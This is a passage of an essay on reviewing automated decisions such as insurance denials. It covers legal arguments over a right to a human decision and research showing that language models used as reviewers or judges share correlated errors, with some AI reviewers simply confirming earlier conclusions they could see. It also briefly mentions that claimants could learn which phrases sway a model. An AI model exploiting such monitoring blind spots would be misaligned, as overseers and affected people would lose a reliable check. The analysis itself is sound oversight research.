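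He also objects to limiting human review to people who lost their case. Some people the system rightly refused will appeal and win, and he expects wealth and education to affect who appeals. He would rather spend the money on testing and improving the system for everybody.

But Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that individual challenges are one way to find out what needs improving. In the Robodebt scheme, individual appeals exposed the faulty averaging years before the government conceded. Huq accepts that case reviews might help diagnose systemic faults, so the disagreement is partly about how much to spend on them.

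His concern about who appeals is also a good argument for automated review. In the earlier example of 3,000 wrong refusals, even a perfect human reviewer could help only the 300 people who appealed. A second system that examined every refusal and caught 30% of the errors would help 900, though it would also approve some people it shouldn't.

### Hearing the person's account

Huq doubts that an explanation from the affected person adds much when the law depends on a fixed list of facts. If coverage ended on 31 March, an emotional appeal doesn't change that date. But the recorded facts may be wrong, as they were for Taylor.

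Software can now process such an account. Michigan's fraud system offered claimants a multiple-choice form, but a language model could process the back-surgery patient's letter, ask which clinic treated her and request its records. For this to count as a hearing, the system needs the power to change the result and a way to check what she tells it. Otherwise, either the letters will have no effect or the most persuasive ones will succeed whether or not they are true. Human reviewers can also be misled by a persuasive letter, but people who learn which phrases sway a model can use them in every appeal it handles.

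### Making somebody answerable

Huq points out that the state often acts without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case. He also argues that people supply the reasons for a machine's decisions when they choose the system's goal and training data. Those choices may justify a general policy, but Taylor needed to know why the check had flagged her so that she could show it was wrong.

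A second system could write an explanation for each case, but if it is a language model, the explanation may be fluent without matching how the first system reached its result. According to Mondaq, the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance from April 2026 suggests that it may be practically impossible to make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model. Adding another opaque model as a reviewer wouldn't solve this problem.

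Responsibility is easier to assign, because the insurer can accept liability for its software's decisions. If the insurer also names a manager who must explain those decisions, the patient may be better off than with the signature of a doctor who had 96 seconds to review the case.

### Showing respect

Huq disputes the common assumption that a human decision is more respectful, at least for systems that process huge numbers of people. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to an official who judges her within minutes and may dislike her, while a machine is at least impersonal. He thinks that, without better evidence, the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which could fade.

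In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to defending automation on the ground that people decide badly. They argue that this defence doesn't account for the emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Huq accepts part of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and for those without good data or a measurable outcome to predict.

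The UK's 2020 exam grades show how an automated check could be accurate and still not address a person's objection. The exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. A second system could have confirmed that the algorithm ran correctly, but this wouldn't have satisfied a student who objected to a grade that depended on earlier pupils' results.

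Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The software would have to meet normal industry standards and avoid flawed training data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses this idea and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade over time.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. But he proposes finding other legal means of strengthening human agency. The right could still survive these criticisms, because Shany (2023) finds that the case for new human rights has rested partly on broad political support, which this right could gain even if Huq's arguments are sound.

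### When a second system adds errors

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and a second system reviews them all. If it reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, it creates 19 new errors. The review reduces total errors only if it corrects more than 19 of the original 50.

| Share of errors caught | Original errors left | New errors | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
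| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |

A reviewing system that catches 80% of the errors in another system's decisions cuts the total by more than 40%. If the two systems share weaknesses that make them fail on the same cases, and this reduces the catch rate to 30%, the review adds more errors than it removes. For example, both systems might treat a missing physiotherapy record as proof that the patient had no physiotherapy.

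The break-even catch rate of 38% applies only to these figures. As with a human reviewer, the rate rises as the first system improves. If the first system made 10 errors in 1,000, the same reviewer would add more errors than it removed even if it caught all 10.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Research on language models suggests that buying the second system from a different company does less to avoid shared blind spots than an organisation might expect.

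In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Improving two models may therefore make them less useful as checks on each other.

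Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of these applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so errors don't explain the whole gap. Still, someone whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on a different model for an independent assessment.

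*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a legal test from October 2026. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

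Two other papers estimate how much independent evidence a panel of models provides when it judges other systems' answers. The calculation divides the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

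These figures don't show how often one model would catch another's errors, because two models could always choose the same wrong answer when both fail and yet rarely fail on the same question. The nine-judge study comes closer because it reports how often all the judges were wrong on the same item. This happened on 51 of its 1,000 items, where no judge could have corrected another. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

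People may be less likely than a second automated system to share the first system's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. This difference is a reason to keep some human reviewers even if they are less accurate than the second system, provided they form a view before seeing the software's answer.

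### Reviewing with a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly. An AI model had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model and other companies' models then looked for the errors.

Two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by the original model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a second company's model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

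The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and its tasks are very different from insurance denials. Reviewers also reported problems that did not match any planted error. Even so, the mixed pair missed more than four in ten of the planted errors, so using a second model does not guarantee a high catch rate.

### Giving the reviewer different information

The back-surgery patient's case suggests that a better way to make a reviewer independent is to give it a different source of information. No matter who built it, a model that relies on the insurer's file will lack her physiotherapy records. A simple program that queries the clinic's records could catch the error, even if it were much less capable than the system it checks.

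The insurer should also withhold the first system's conclusion from the second. Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers could see previous reviewers' conclusions and simply confirmed them. That pilot was small and has also not been published in a journal, but withholding the conclusion takes almost no effort.

To measure the catch rate, the insurer could test the second system on 200 denials that independent clinicians, with full records, have found to be wrong. These should be real mistakes by the first system, because invented ones may be easier for the second system to catch and so hide the blind spots the two share. If the second system caught 60 of the 200, its true catch rate would probably be between 24% and 37%. If it also wrongly reversed 2% of correct decisions, it would need a catch rate of 38% to break even.

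Such a system might still be useful if the insurer limited what happens when it disagrees, for example by letting it only turn refusals into approvals. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals. With a 30% catch rate, the second system corrects 15 wrong refusals and creates 19 wrong approvals. The number of errors rises, but total harm falls if a wrong refusal does more than about 1.3 times (19/15) as much harm as a wrong approval. Laws that restrict only denials also allow this kind of reversal.

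Alternatively, the insurer could send each case on which the two systems disagree to a doctor. She would get 34 cases, 15 of them wrong refusals, and at ten minutes each she could finish in under six hours. She would not see the other 35 wrong refusals, because both systems had made the same mistake.
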